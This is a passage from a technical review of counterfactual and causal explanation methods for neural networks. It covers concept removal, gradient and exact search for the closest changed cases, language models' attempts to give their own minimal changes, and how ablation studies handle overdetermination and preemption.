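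The first concept removed had an index of 32% for gender and 5% for occupation, and was most closely associated with explicit markers such as "she" and "his". The eighth mattered about equally for both, and came from biographies in occupations with an uneven balance of men and women, such as dietitians and software engineers. Knowing only a person's occupation is enough to guess their gender correctly 62% of the time, so Jourdan treats 62% as the lowest accuracy worth aiming for.

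The results show that a classifier can predict occupations equally well without the most gendered concepts, but not that the original predictions were independent of gender. Jourdan trained a new classifier after each removal, and it may have learned to rely on other information. Accuracy can also stay almost the same when many predictions change. If 50 predictions in a thousand changed from right to wrong and 49 from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. To test the prediction of "nurse", a tester should remove the concept from that one embedding and run the original classifier on the result.

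Even then, the effect of removing the gender concept depends on what an amount of zero represents. If the amount is around 1 for men and −1 for women, setting it to zero produces a summary that is neither typically male nor typically female. If the amount is around 3 for men and 1 for women, zero is further from the typical amount for men than the typical amount for women is. As with "is" and "are", a tester who wants to know what the network would have predicted for a man should insert an amount that is typical of men.

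Jourdan and colleagues state that the concepts must be *orthogonal* (at right angles to each other) for a removal to be complete. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the gender concept is (1, 0) and the occupation concept is (0.6, 0.8). A text that contains 2 units of the first and 1 of the second has the embedding (2.6, 0.8). Removing the gender concept leaves (0.6, 0.8), which still has 0.6 in the gender direction. The tester could set the first number to zero as well, but that would damage the occupation concept. If the occupation concept were (0, 1), removing gender would change the embedding from (2, 1) to (0, 1) and leave nothing in the gender direction. In their experiments, it was harder to make gender unpredictable without losing accuracy on occupations when TaCo used concepts that were statistically independent but not orthogonal than when it used orthogonal ones.

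Jourdan and colleagues go further and claim that no model can recover the removed information. A model could still recover the amount of the removed concept unless the remaining concepts contain no clue to it, and having the concepts at right angles to each other doesn't guarantee that. The claim is false for gender, which a classifier still predicted with 79.4% accuracy after four concepts were removed. They acknowledge that a single concept may contain information about both gender and occupation, and in that case no choice of concepts to remove will separate the two.

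### Tying a factor to activations

To claim that some activations represent gender, or whether a subject is plural, a tester needs a rule that translates activations into factors. This rule is part of the counterfactual model because it determines what is true in each case. The rule is usually obvious for an input, but the tester has to find it for activations inside a network, and a flexible enough rule can make almost any claim true.

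Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a result of this kind. Their result concerns a common test of whether a network carries out a certain algorithm. The tester trains a reversible map that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, and assigns some of these to a variable in the algorithm. The tester then swaps those coordinates between two inputs, converts the result back into activations and lets the network finish. If the network's output usually matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap, the tester concludes that the network represents the variable.

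Their theorem says that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task. It assumes that:

- the inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- every layer keeps different inputs distinct;
- every layer has some setting that leads to each possible output;
- the steps of the algorithm fit into the order of the layers;
- the network solves the task.

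The first two assumptions let the map identify which input the network received and look up the value that the algorithm's variable would have. The third ensures that some setting of the activations always makes the network give the required output after the swap, and the map can return that setting. The map then carries out the algorithm itself, regardless of what the network was computing.

The theorem only says that such a map exists, so finding one could have been impossible in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on a task in which a language model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The hypothetical algorithm first works out the order of the names. With a flexible map, the match was perfect even for untrained models with random weights. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the space of activations,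 the match came close to perfect only after full training.

Flexible maps don't always succeed. In a simpler task, in which a network compares pairs of inputs, they could not match the network to an algorithm that copies the first input, probably because the maps were still too small. Where a factor appears to be located can also depend on the map. In the same task, flexible maps found the result of an intermediate comparison in every layer, while linear maps found it in the early layers but much less reliably in the third.

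A tester should therefore restrict the map before looking at the results, for example to single units or linear functions, and also try it on a copy of the network with random weights. If the match is equally good on the random copy, the match comes from the map. However, a linear map can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated way, so finding nothing with a linear map is weak evidence that the factor is absent.

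### Which causal claims the evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often make stronger causal claims than their experiments support. They distinguish three kinds of claim, following Pearl. Suppose a chatbot refuses certain requests. If we can predict refusals from the activations in some layer, we have found a correlation, but the model may not use those activations. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, we have found an effect of the intervention over the prompts we tested. The third kind of claim is that the model would have refused a particular prompt if a certain activation had been different. Counterfactual tests of individual predictions are meant to establish claims of this third kind, which Joshi and colleagues consider largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

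That seems too pessimistic about claims about the network alone, since a tester can rerun the network on the same prompt with one activation changed. The weights supply all the equations, and the input supplies the background conditions. If the model samples its answers, the tester can reuse the random draws. But the rerun doesn't show whether the changed activation stands for honesty, gender or anything else people have a name for. Their caution is justified on that point, and it agrees with the results of Sutter and colleagues.

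Joshi and colleagues also warn that patching shows only that a change is sufficient to shift the output on average, not that the component is necessary. In the example with "The manager", inserting the activation 11 was sufficient for "are", given the rest of that sentence. The same run shows that "is" depended on the unit not being at 11. It doesn't show that "is" required exactly 9, since any value below 10 would have produced it. It also doesn't show that the unit matters in other sentences, or that it is the only place where the model represents grammatical number. Researchers usually imply both of these last two claims when they call a group of units "the mechanism" for a behaviour.

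To estimate how common such overstatements are, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers about the internal workings of models. About half could be read as stronger than the method allowed. That result depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which many authors may use more loosely, so the figure is better evidence of how the field words its claims than of how many of its findings are wrong.

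## Finding the closest cases

A tester who starts with a factor to change can usually work out the closest cases without the network and then run it only on those. Most published methods instead start with a different prediction and look for the closest cases that produce it. This search is much harder because which cases qualify depends on the network, and nobody can find those cases just by inspecting its weights.

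### Gradient search

Wachter and colleagues turn the search into a minimization. Let $x$ be the actual case, $f$ the network's score and $y'$ the score that the tester wants. They look for the case $x'$ that minimizes

$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term penalizes missing the target, the second is the distance from the actual case, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. An optimizer like those used to train networks computes the direction in which this total falls fastest, moves $x'$ a small step that way and repeats.

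The weight $\lambda$ has to grow during the search. Suppose a network approves loans at a score of 100, an applicant scores 80, and each extra £1,000 of income adds one point. The search minimises $\lambda(20-t)^2+t$, where $t$ is the rise in her income in thousands of pounds. When $\lambda$ is 0.01, the search leaves her income unchanged. When $\lambda$ is 0.1, 1 and 10, it raises her income by £15,000, £19,500 and £19,950. Wachter and colleagues therefore increase $\lambda$ until the result is close enough to the target. But even a rise of £19,950 leaves her just short of approval, so a tester should aim slightly above the threshold and check the result by running the network on it.

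A more serious problem is that the search can stop at a case that isn't the closest. Suppose a network reads a single number $x$, approves when its score is at least 1, and computes the score as

$$0.2x+1.4\max(0,\,-x-1)$$

The actual value is $x=0$, where the score is 0. The network approves at $x=-2$ and $x=5$, so the closest approved case is $x=-2$. But a small step left from 0 lowers the score (to −0.2 at $x=-1$), while a small step right raises it. The search therefore moves right and, as $\lambda$ grows, settles near 5. It stops there because every small step makes the total worse, even though this case is two and a half times as far away as the closest one.

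Wachter and colleagues reduce this risk by starting from several random values and keeping the best result. In the example, if $\lambda$ is already large, any start below −1 leads to a case near −2, and ten starts chosen uniformly at random between −10 and 10 would almost certainly include one. With dozens of features, however, the starts that lead to the closest case may be a tiny fraction of all possible starts, and the tester can't tell from the output that the search has missed them.

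Gradient search also treats every feature as continuous. On the law school data, it first returned race values such as 0.49 and 2.02, although only 0 and 1 are allowed. Wachter and colleagues then ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the closer result. That works for one yes/no feature, but twenty of them would require about a million runs.

Other heuristics miss different cases. White and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, change one feature at a time in regular steps and hold the rest fixed. Suppose a network approves couples who earn at least 80 between them, and one couple earns 40 and 30. The method would find a rise of 10 for either partner, but not a rise of 5 for each, which is closer by Euclidean distance. If a prediction changes only when two features change together, the method finds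 nothing.

### Exact search

Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, write the whole network as a logical formula instead of searching step by step. For a ReLU unit, which replaces negative totals with zero, the formula requires that either the total $z$ is at least 0 and the activation is $z$, or $z$ is negative and the activation is 0. They add the conditions that the prediction is different and that the distance is at most $\delta$. A program called an SMT solver then either finds an input that meets all the conditions or proves that none exists.

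Each answer narrows the range in which the closest distance can lie. In the example with one number, if we know that the distance is at most 10, the search begins like this:

| Is there an approved case within this distance? | Answer | Closest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | At most 5 |
| 2.5 | Yes | At most 2.5 |
| 1.25 | No | More than 1.25 |
| 1.875 | No | More than 1.875 |
| 2.1875 | Yes | At most 2.1875 |

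Each question halves the range, so ten questions locate the closest distance to within a thousandth of the original range. The case the solver returns may be further away than the closest one, but by no more than the remaining range.

The answer "no" can be useful even to a tester who starts from a factor. If no case within a distance of 1.875 gets a different prediction, then the prediction does not depend on any factor that is absent from at least one case within that distance, so one proof can settle the tests for many factors.

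Karimi and colleagues tested the method on 500 people from each of three datasets about income, credit and reoffending. Averaged over several kinds of model, the cases it found were 70%, 75% and 21% closer than those found by earlier methods. But for neural networks, they compared it only with picking the nearest person in the dataset who had the other prediction, so the results don't show how much exact search improves on gradient search.

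*Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) reports that the SMT method may never finish on a network with as few as 20 units. It instead uses mixed-integer programming, which optimizes a quantity when some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU unit gets a variable that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear formula and the closest case is easy to find, but 20 units have over a million combinations of states.

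The solver avoids most of these combinations by calculating which values each unit can take near the actual case. In the example, $-x-1$ is negative for every $x$ within 0.9 of 0, so the unit is off throughout that range. The score is then $0.2x$, which is at most 0.18, so no case that close can be approved. Two of the three versions that Mohammadi and colleagues tried therefore start with a very small distance and double it until they find a case, then narrow the range as before.

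On networks with two layers of ten units, Mohammadi and colleagues' method was faster than DiCE, a popular heuristic that used gradients in this comparison, and found closer cases. DiCE also failed to find any case for two of 500 people in the income dataset. On larger networks DiCE was sometimes faster, but its cases were further away. Rounding errors on these networks also meant that Mohammadi and colleagues' solver sometimes found no case or returned one that was too far away. Running the network on a returned case shows whether the prediction changes, but not whether the solver missed a closer one. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest comparing two versions of their method.

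Finding adversarial examples for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every such network, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Asher and colleagues write that fast techniques for adversarial perturbations can generate the minimal changes their theory needs. Those techniques find small changes quickly, but a fast technique that always found the smallest change would also solve the NP-complete problem.

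### When one changed case is not enough

One changed case does not show that a prediction depends on a factor, because other cases without the factor may be just as close to the original. For example, if the nearest approved version of a loan application replaces "shop assistant" with "nurse", the network may still refuse the application with every other occupation on the form.

When only a few cases tie, the tester can run the network on all of them. When there are too many, an exact solver can settle the matter without a list. The tester first finds the smallest distance at which any case lacks the factor, then asks whether any case at that distance lacks the factor and keeps the original prediction. If the solver proves that there is none, the prediction changes in all the closest cases and so depends on the factor. If the solver finds one, it doesn't. (When features vary continuously,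 both questions have to allow a small tolerance in the distance.)

### Listing every closest case

Someone who wants to know all the nearest ways to get a different prediction still needs a complete list. Ignatiev and colleagues measured how long such lists take to compute. They took up to 200 inputs from each of 21 datasets, with 7 to 60 features, and tried to explain 3,755 predictions on a laptop, allowing five minutes for each explanation. They listed closest cases only for models made of decision trees. A tree compares each number with fixed thresholds, which divide its possible values into finitely many intervals, so a "case" can be a combination of intervals. In a neural network, if raising an income to any amount above some level changes the prediction, infinitely many cases are equally close because each changes only one feature.

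The full search ran out of time on 428 predictions, or 11% of the total. It took a median of 2.2 seconds per prediction and a mean of at least 52 seconds. The lists it completed contained a median of 19 cases and a mean of 118. The unfinished lists were probably longer than most, so these counts understate how many closest cases there are.

The alternative that Ignatiev and colleagues propose names the features to change and the features to hold. It finished on every prediction, with a median of half a second for the tree models. The method has two stages:

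1. Let every feature change, then go through them one by one. If the prediction can still change with a feature held at its actual value, hold that feature from then on. The features that remain free are the ones to change.
2. Take a case in which only those features differ and the prediction is new. Go through the other features and release each one that the new prediction doesn't need. The features that remain are the ones to hold.

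Each check takes one query to an exact solver, so the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of features. The method is fast partly because it solves an easier problem than finding the fewest possible changes. Its first stage guarantees only that none of the changes is superfluous. Suppose the prediction changes if feature A changes, or if B and C change together. If the method checks A first, it finds that the prediction can change while A stays the same, so it holds A fixed. It then returns B and C, although changing A alone would have given a closer case.

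Ignatiev and colleagues also applied the method to neural networks and compared it with three heuristics. DiCE now sampled cases at random instead of following gradients. Growing Spheres samples random points in layers around the actual case, then tries to undo unnecessary changes. The third was a software version of Wachter and colleagues' search. The first three columns describe each method's results, and the last gives the share of its successes in which the new method changed no more features than it did:

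| Method | Predictions changed, out of 3,755 | Features changed (mean) | Time (mean) | New method changed no more features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 3,755 | 2.1 | 0.3 s | |
| DiCE | 3,755 | 2.1 | 0.4 s | 80% |
| Growing Spheres | 3,692 | 9.8 | 27.6 s | 97% |
| Wachter and colleagues | 3,357 | 20.1 | 4.2 s | 99.7% |

In the other 20% of cases, DiCE changed fewer features than the new method, which is direct evidence that the new method often misses the closest case by this measure. On a dataset of DNA sequences, the new method changed 6.1 features on average, and DiCE changed 4.2.

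The comparison is unfair to Wachter and colleagues' search in one respect. The search minimizes the total size of the changes, so it may leave tiny changes in many features, and the comparison counts each of them as a full change. But failing to change the prediction is a failure under either measure. On a dataset called threeOf9, the search succeeded on only 10 of 200 inputs, although changing a single feature was enough for every one of them. A tester who took the 190 failures as evidence that no nearby case gets a different prediction would have been wrong every time. An exact solver can prove that no such case exists, but a failed heuristic search can't.

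The new method's explanations were much less flexible for networks than for trees. An explanation names some features to change and others to hold fixed, and an applicant who follows it can let the rest vary. For trees, 58% of the features were free to vary, but for networks only 17% were, and more than a fifth of the explanations allowed no variation at all. One reason is that the solver often returned a case that had barely crossed the decision boundary. When Ignatiev and colleagues moved the new case further past the boundary, using the same changed features, the share of free features rose to 22%.

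Each of these networks had 24 hidden units and between 273 and 1,121 trained parameters. Llama 3.3 70B, the language model in the earlier test with house prices, has about 70 billion, more than 60 million times as many as the largest network. Since each extra unit can double the number of on-off combinations, there is little reason to expect the same solvers to work on such a model.

A tester can still get an exact answer from a large model by limiting the test to a fixed list of cases, as Mayne and colleagues did with their 1,600 houses. The model's size then affects only how much computation each run takes. However, the answer isn't guaranteed to hold for houses with a feature or value outside the list.

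### Asking a language model for its own closest case

Since language models can answer questions about their own decisions, a tester might simply ask one for the smallest change that would alter its prediction. Mayne and colleagues compared seven models' answers with the true closest cases, which they found by running each model on every case. The models predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1.5 million and whether a patient had heart disease. An answer was valid if the model changed its prediction when it saw the altered case in a new conversation. Overshoot is the extra distance beyond the closest case, as a percentage of the largest possible distance. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B and for o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI:

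| Model and task | Valid | Overshoot | Valid when asked for the smallest change | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, income | 100% | 13.9% | 15.2% | 3.1% |
| Llama, house prices | 100% | 40.9% | 10.3% | 1.0% |
| Llama, heart disease | 100% | 29.5% | 25.3% | 1.1% |
| o3, income | 100% | 16.3% | 49.6% | 1.8% |
| o3, house prices | 100% | 41.9% | 40.3% | 1.5% |
| o3, heart disease | 100% | 49.9% | 31.8% | 2.1% |

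(Llama's income figures are identical to those that Mayne and colleagues give for Gower's distance in their comparison of four distances. They describe that comparison as using house prices, but it probably used incomes.)

The overshoot figures include only valid answers, so the low figures in the last column come from the minority of attempts that worked. Across all models and tasks, the answer was exactly a closest case 3% of the time when the model was free to choose, and 15% of the time when it was required to make the smallest change.

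The large changes were valid but uninformative. When o3 had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it chose the largest house on the list 46% of the time. That house had 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Almost any model would classify it as expensive, so the answer doesn't show where o3's boundary between cheap and expensive lies. The small changes are more likely to mislead a tester who doesn't check them, because most would not have produced the prediction the model said they would.

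Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. Trouble with the distance formula can't be the full explanation, because o3 always picked the nearest of four houses when asked to, and two other reasoning models almost always did. Llama's predictions were also stable enough to have a boundary. When they reworded the income question in 50 ways, 91% of Llama's invalid answers stayed invalid under every wording.

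The written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 70B provided a better clue. In 30 samples, the model never tried to predict its own answer to the altered case, and it often wrote as if another model would make the decision. But instructing it to make such predictions for at least five candidates raised the share of valid answers only from 21% to 23%. Mayne and colleagues point out that common training methods never reward a model for predicting how it would respond in a separate conversation.

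Later results appear better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama and Qwen models to make the smallest edits to texts that would change the models' own answers. On film reviews, the smallest models succeeded 4% and 12% of the time, and the largest 89% and 87%. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the smallest succeeded 20% and 51% of the time, and the largest 89% and 94%. Success rates rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

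These success rates are far higher than those of Mayne and colleagues' models when asked for the smallest change, but the two studies measure closeness differently. Kalyvas and colleagues compared each edited text with the original, not with the closest text that would have changed the answer, which nobody can find by trying all the possibilities. They also say that their edits need not be minimal. In their sample prompt, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", though a much smaller edit might have been enough.

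There are also signs of the same trade-off. The researchers sometimes told a model to list the decisive words first and then change as few of them as possible. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, this raised similarity to the original from 0.78 to 0.89 (where 1 means identical) but lowered the success rate from 94% to 83%.

A model's explanations can also indicate roughly what matters to its answers without showing where its decision boundary lies. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help other models predict how it will respond to altered questions, and help more than explanations from a different model. For example, an explanation that mentions an employee's short time at a company could suggest that a longer time would change the prediction, even if it doesn't specify how much longer.

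Training may improve this kind of self-knowledge. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. Both became much better at judging whether they would have answered differently without a hint in the prompt, although the training had not covered such questions. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) examines whether a model trained this way might merely learn to repeat facts about its earlier self. It reports that the trained models' explanations followed changes in their own behaviour, even though the explanations they learned from described the original model. In both studies, however, the researchers specified the change, and the model only had to predict its effect. Finding the smallest change that alters an answer is harder, because the model has to make accurate predictions for many candidate changes close to its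 decision boundary.

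## Causes that a single-factor test misses

Even a tester who finds every closest case can miss causes by removing one factor at a time. Consider again the classifier that outputs 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, or when $x_3$ is 1. This time the actual case is (1,1,1), which gets the output 1:

| Features changed to 0 | New case | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (0,1,1) | 1 |
| $x_2$ | (1,0,1) | 1 |
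| $x_3$ | (1,1,0) | 1 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | (0,0,1) | 1 |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ | (0,1,0) | 0 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | (1,0,0) | 0 |

The output does not depend on any single feature. The features still contribute to it, because removing $x_3$ together with either of the others changes the output.

As with the two light switches, the "if" clause has to change both factors: "if $x_1$ and $x_3$ had both been 0". The clause "if $x_1$ and $x_3$ had not both been 1" is also true when only one of them changes, and the output then stays at 1.

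### Overdetermination, preemption and broken chains

An outcome is *overdetermined* when two or more factors are present and each would have been enough to produce it alone. At (1,1,1), one such factor is that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, and the other is that $x_3$ is 1. In a philosophical example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would have shattered if only one of them had thrown. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis thought such cases were unsuitable for testing a theory of causation because people have no clear judgments about them. A tester can't set them aside so easily, because someone who asks what a network relied on needs an answer in these cases too.

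In *preemption*, one factor produces the outcome, but a backup would have produced it otherwise. Examples are the assassin with a colleague in reserve and Suzy's rock arriving just before Billy's. Lewis's causal chains work for the assassin case but not for the rocks, because Billy's rock is already on its way while Suzy's is in the air, so the shattering doesn't depend on any stage of her rock's flight.

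We could reply that a slightly later shattering would have been a different event, so the actual shattering does depend on Suzy's throw. Lewis rejected the general policy of treating any difference in when or how an event occurs as making it a different event. If a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner affects when and how the death occurs, so under that policy the dinner would be a cause of death.

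Counterfactual dependence is also not *transitive*, meaning that it can hold at every link of a chain but fail between its first and last events. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder's rolling, but the survival does not depend on the boulder's rolling, since the hiker would also have lived if it had stayed where it was. Lewis's definition makes causation transitive, so it implies that the boulder caused the hiker to survive. Lewis accepted this and argued that people resist it because they confuse what boulders generally do with what this one did.

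A tiny network can have the same structure. A unit $b$ copies an input $a$, the score is $b-a$, and the network predicts "safe" if the score is at least 0. When $a$ is 1, $b$ is also 1 and the score is 0. If the tester sets only $b$ to 0, the score falls to −1 and the prediction changes, so the prediction depends on $b$, which depends on $a$. But if the tester changes $a$ to 0, $b$ also becomes 0, the score stays at 0 and the network still predicts "safe".

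### Why ablation studies inherit these problems

An ablation study replaces an internal activation and checks whether the output changes. Mueller argues that such studies apply Lewis's test to one component at a time and so fail in the same ways. Redundant causes are probably more common in a network than in everyday cases, such as two rocks hitting the same bottle at the same moment, because the units in a layer all act together and many of them are likely to have similar effects.

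Suppose two units $a_1$ and $a_2$ feed a later unit whose activation is $\sigma(10a_1+10a_2-5)$. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which flattens out near 0 and 1. With both units at 1, the later activation is almost exactly 1. Setting only one of them to 0 lowers it to 0.993, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0.007. Researchers who test one unit at a time and keep only those with an effect above, say, 0.05 would discard both.

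Mueller's examples of preemption in real language models come from two 2023 papers. One reported backup attention heads. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in a text, and a backup head contributes little unless researchers disable another head, in which case it takes over. The other paper reported similar compensation, known as the Hydra effect. According to Mueller, ordinary ablation finds the main component but misses the backup unless the researcher disables the main one first.

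Disabling one attention head at a time can reveal a main head that has a backup only if the backup compensates incompletely. Suppose the main head adds 10 to a score and the backup makes up 80% of any shortfall. Disabling the main head lowers the score from 10 to 8, disabling the backup changes nothing, and disabling both lowers the score to 0. The single-factor test detects the main head but measures its effect as 2, although that head supplied all 10 points. If the backup made up the whole shortfall, the test would miss both heads.

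Non-transitivity can leave gaps in *circuits*, the networks of components that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. Many methods keep a component only if removing it changes the output, so they can miss components that explain how an important part came about. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list. An earlier study had found a feature that promotes the next item, but nothing that led to this feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's own activation as the outcome. This search found features that detect individual numbers, then features for lists of numbers, then features for increasing lists. It also found features for numbers in citations, which may reflect the texts in the sample more than how the model counts. However, a search that keeps every local link soon produces a circuit too large to understand.

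Dependence is transitive along a chain if the first component can produce every value of the middle one and every path from the first to the last runs through the middle one. In the "safe" network, $a$ also affects the score directly, so $b$ is not a bottleneck that every path runs through. Mueller sees no reason to expect single neurons or attention heads to be bottlenecks. The full set of activations at the end of a layer can be one, but it is too large to interpret.

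Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference.

### What researchers have found since

Before looking at the newer results, it helps to know what overdetermination would look like in the data. Suppose two components A and B together produce an output of size 1, which disappears if both are gone:

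| How A and B combine | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Their contributions add up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If either is enough, the joint loss is larger than the sum of the separate losses. If both are needed, it is smaller.

The clearest example of the first pattern comes from *The Kinetics of Training* (2026), which followed language models through training. In the smallest model, just after one ability appeared, exactly two attention heads were individually necessary for it. Late in training, removing any one head left accuracy unchanged at 0.95. The paper attributes this to the ability having spread into interchangeable copies, which comes close to the demonstration that Mueller found missing. However, removing one head at a time can't show whether the copies were all active before the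 removal (overdetermination) or some took over afterwards (preemption). Researchers could find out by checking whether the other heads' activations change when one head is removed.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model with specially designed units, some of which distinguish function words such as "the" from content words. Disabling one of these units barely affected the model's predictions, but removing a whole block had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects. This is good evidence of redundancy in that model, but weak evidence about standard models because its design is unusual.

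Researchers also describe some results as redundancy when they show the opposite pattern, in which removing components together has less effect than the sum of the single removals. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studied a model trained on cell biology. Removing two features together had 0.74 times the summed effect of removing each alone, and removing three had 0.59 times. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that removing ten components together reduced a language model's overconfidence much more than any single removal did, but less than the sum of the ten. Such components may overlap or rely on each other, but that doesn't cause a single-factor test to miss them.

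There is also evidence against backups. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the circuits that four models use to distinguish living from non-living things. After removing each circuit, the researchers searched the rest of the model for a replacement. The original circuits had to score at least 0.85 for how faithfully they reproduced the model's behaviour, and the best replacement in any model scored about 0.0004. A complete spare copy is therefore very unlikely for this concept. A backup that shares parts with the original could still exist, because removing the whole circuit would disable the backup too.

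*Representation in large language models* (2025) calls overdetermination ubiquitous in neural networks. That claim is too strong on this evidence, because whether overdetermination occurs seems to depend on the behaviour and even on the stage of training. A tester who finds that removing one candidate cause changes nothing should check whether the behaviour is overdetermined.

### Do graded effects solve the problem?

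One objection is that these difficulties arise only because the test has a yes-or-no result. A network computes scores, and a factor that doesn't change the prediction may still change the score. Lewis proposed a similar change to his own theory in 2000. In the later theory, c *influences* e if a range of small alterations to c would have led to different versions of e, and causes are events linked to their effects by chains of influence. If Suzy had thrown a lighter rock, or thrown it a moment sooner, the bottle would have shattered differently. The same alterations to Billy's throw would have made no difference, so the theory gives the correct result that Suzy's throw was the cause.

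The theory also handles a case in which a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" and the soldiers obey the major because majors outrank sergeants. If the major had shouted something else, the soldiers would have done something else, but changing the sergeant's order in the same way would have had no effect.

However, the theory needs a measure of distance between alterations. If Billy had thrown much earlier, his rock would have arrived first and the bottle would have shattered differently. To avoid counting Billy's throw as a cause, Lewis has to say that this alteration is too distant to matter. The theory also counts too many things as causes. Rain in December may delay a forest fire from January to February, and so influence it, but most people would not say that the rain caused the fire.

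Networks have the same two problems. One version of the classifier adds up its features with weights 1, 1 and 2. At (1,1,1) the total is 4. Removing $x_1$ or $x_2$ lowers it to 3, and removing $x_3$ lowers it to 2, so the graded test detects all three features. At (1,0,1) the total is 3, and removing $x_1$ lowers it to 2. But $x_1$ plays no part in producing the output there, because it can only help together with $x_2$, which is 0. The graded test wrongly counts $x_1$ as a cause, as it does the December rain.

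The result also depends on how the network computes its answer. Another network could take the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$, then output the larger of that number and $x_3$. It gives the same outputs as the first network for all eight inputs. But at (1,1,1), removing any one feature leaves its score at exactly 1, so the graded test doesn't identify any feature as a cause.

Mueller also notes that measuring effects by degree doesn't help with the "safe" network, where the end-to-end effect is zero even though both links are strong. Researchers who measure graded effects, Mueller adds, usually keep only components above some threshold, which turns the result back into a list of causes and non-causes. Graded effects do help when contributions add up, so a tester who has the scores should look at them, but an unchanged score doesn't prove that a factor played no part.

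### Holding other facts at their actual values

Halpern and Pearl's theory of *actual causes* deals with preemption differently, by letting the tester hold some facts in place while changing others. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, set out the current version, known as the modified definition. In a structural causal model, a set of facts $X=x$ is an actual cause of an outcome if:

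1. $X=x$ and the outcome are both actually true;
2. there are other values $x'$ for $X$, and a set $W$ of other variables (possibly empty), such that changing $X$ to $x'$ while holding $W$ at its *actual* values prevents the outcome;
3. no smaller part of $X=x$ meets the second condition.

When $W$ is empty, the second condition is ordinary counterfactual dependence. Suppose Suzy's rock arrives first, so Billy's rock never hits the bottle. We can hold that fact fixed. If Suzy had not thrown and Billy's rock had still not hit, the bottle would have stayed whole, so Suzy's throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw is not an actual cause, because Suzy's rock still hits the bottle when we remove his throw, whichever actual facts we hold fixed. The boulder is not a cause of the hiker's survival, because without it the hiker survives whether or not we hold the ducking fixed.

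At (1,1,1), the definition gives two actual causes: $x_1$ and $x_3$ together, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ together. No feature is a cause by itself, but each belongs to at least one cause. The features don't influence each other, so holding the unchanged ones at their actual values is the same as leaving them alone. The improvement comes entirely from testing sets of features and requiring that a set contain no superfluous ones.

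No single feature is a cause here, which may seem odd. Some philosophers would let the tester hold other variables at values they did not actually have. If we set $x_3$ to 0, the output depends on $x_1$, which then counts as a cause by itself. But at (1,0,1), the same method lets us set $x_2$ to 1 and $x_3$ to 0, which makes the output depend on $x_1$ even though $x_1$ contributed nothing to the actual output. The modified definition avoids this problem by holding other variables only at their actual values.

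Holding facts in place is more useful when a decision has intermediate steps. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, imagine a bank that checks only men's credit and rejects everyone else. A woman with bad credit applies and is rejected. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still rejected her. If her credit had been good, the bank would still have rejected her without checking it. Neither factor passes a single-factor test. But the woman did not fail a credit check, because the bank never ran one. If she had been a man and had still not failed a check, she would have received the loan, so her gender is an actual cause of the rejection and her credit is not.

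This verdict depends on the order of the bank's steps, which a tester can't discover just by submitting altered applications. Another bank might check credit first, reject everyone with bad credit and then reject the remaining women. Both banks accept exactly the men with good credit, so they make the same decision about every applicant. But at the second bank, the actual cause of this woman's rejection is her credit. To tell such cases apart in a neural network, a tester would have to find internal activations that correspond to the intermediate steps. Input tests alone can only show that changing gender and credit together would have changed the decision.

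### Finding every minimal cause

In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) compute the actual causes of a network's predictions when its yes/no inputs influence each other. In their main example, a network classifies a loan applicant as high risk, with a score of 0.66 against a threshold of 0.5. The applicant has high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, but no unsecured exposure (roughly, unsecured debt) and no guarantor.

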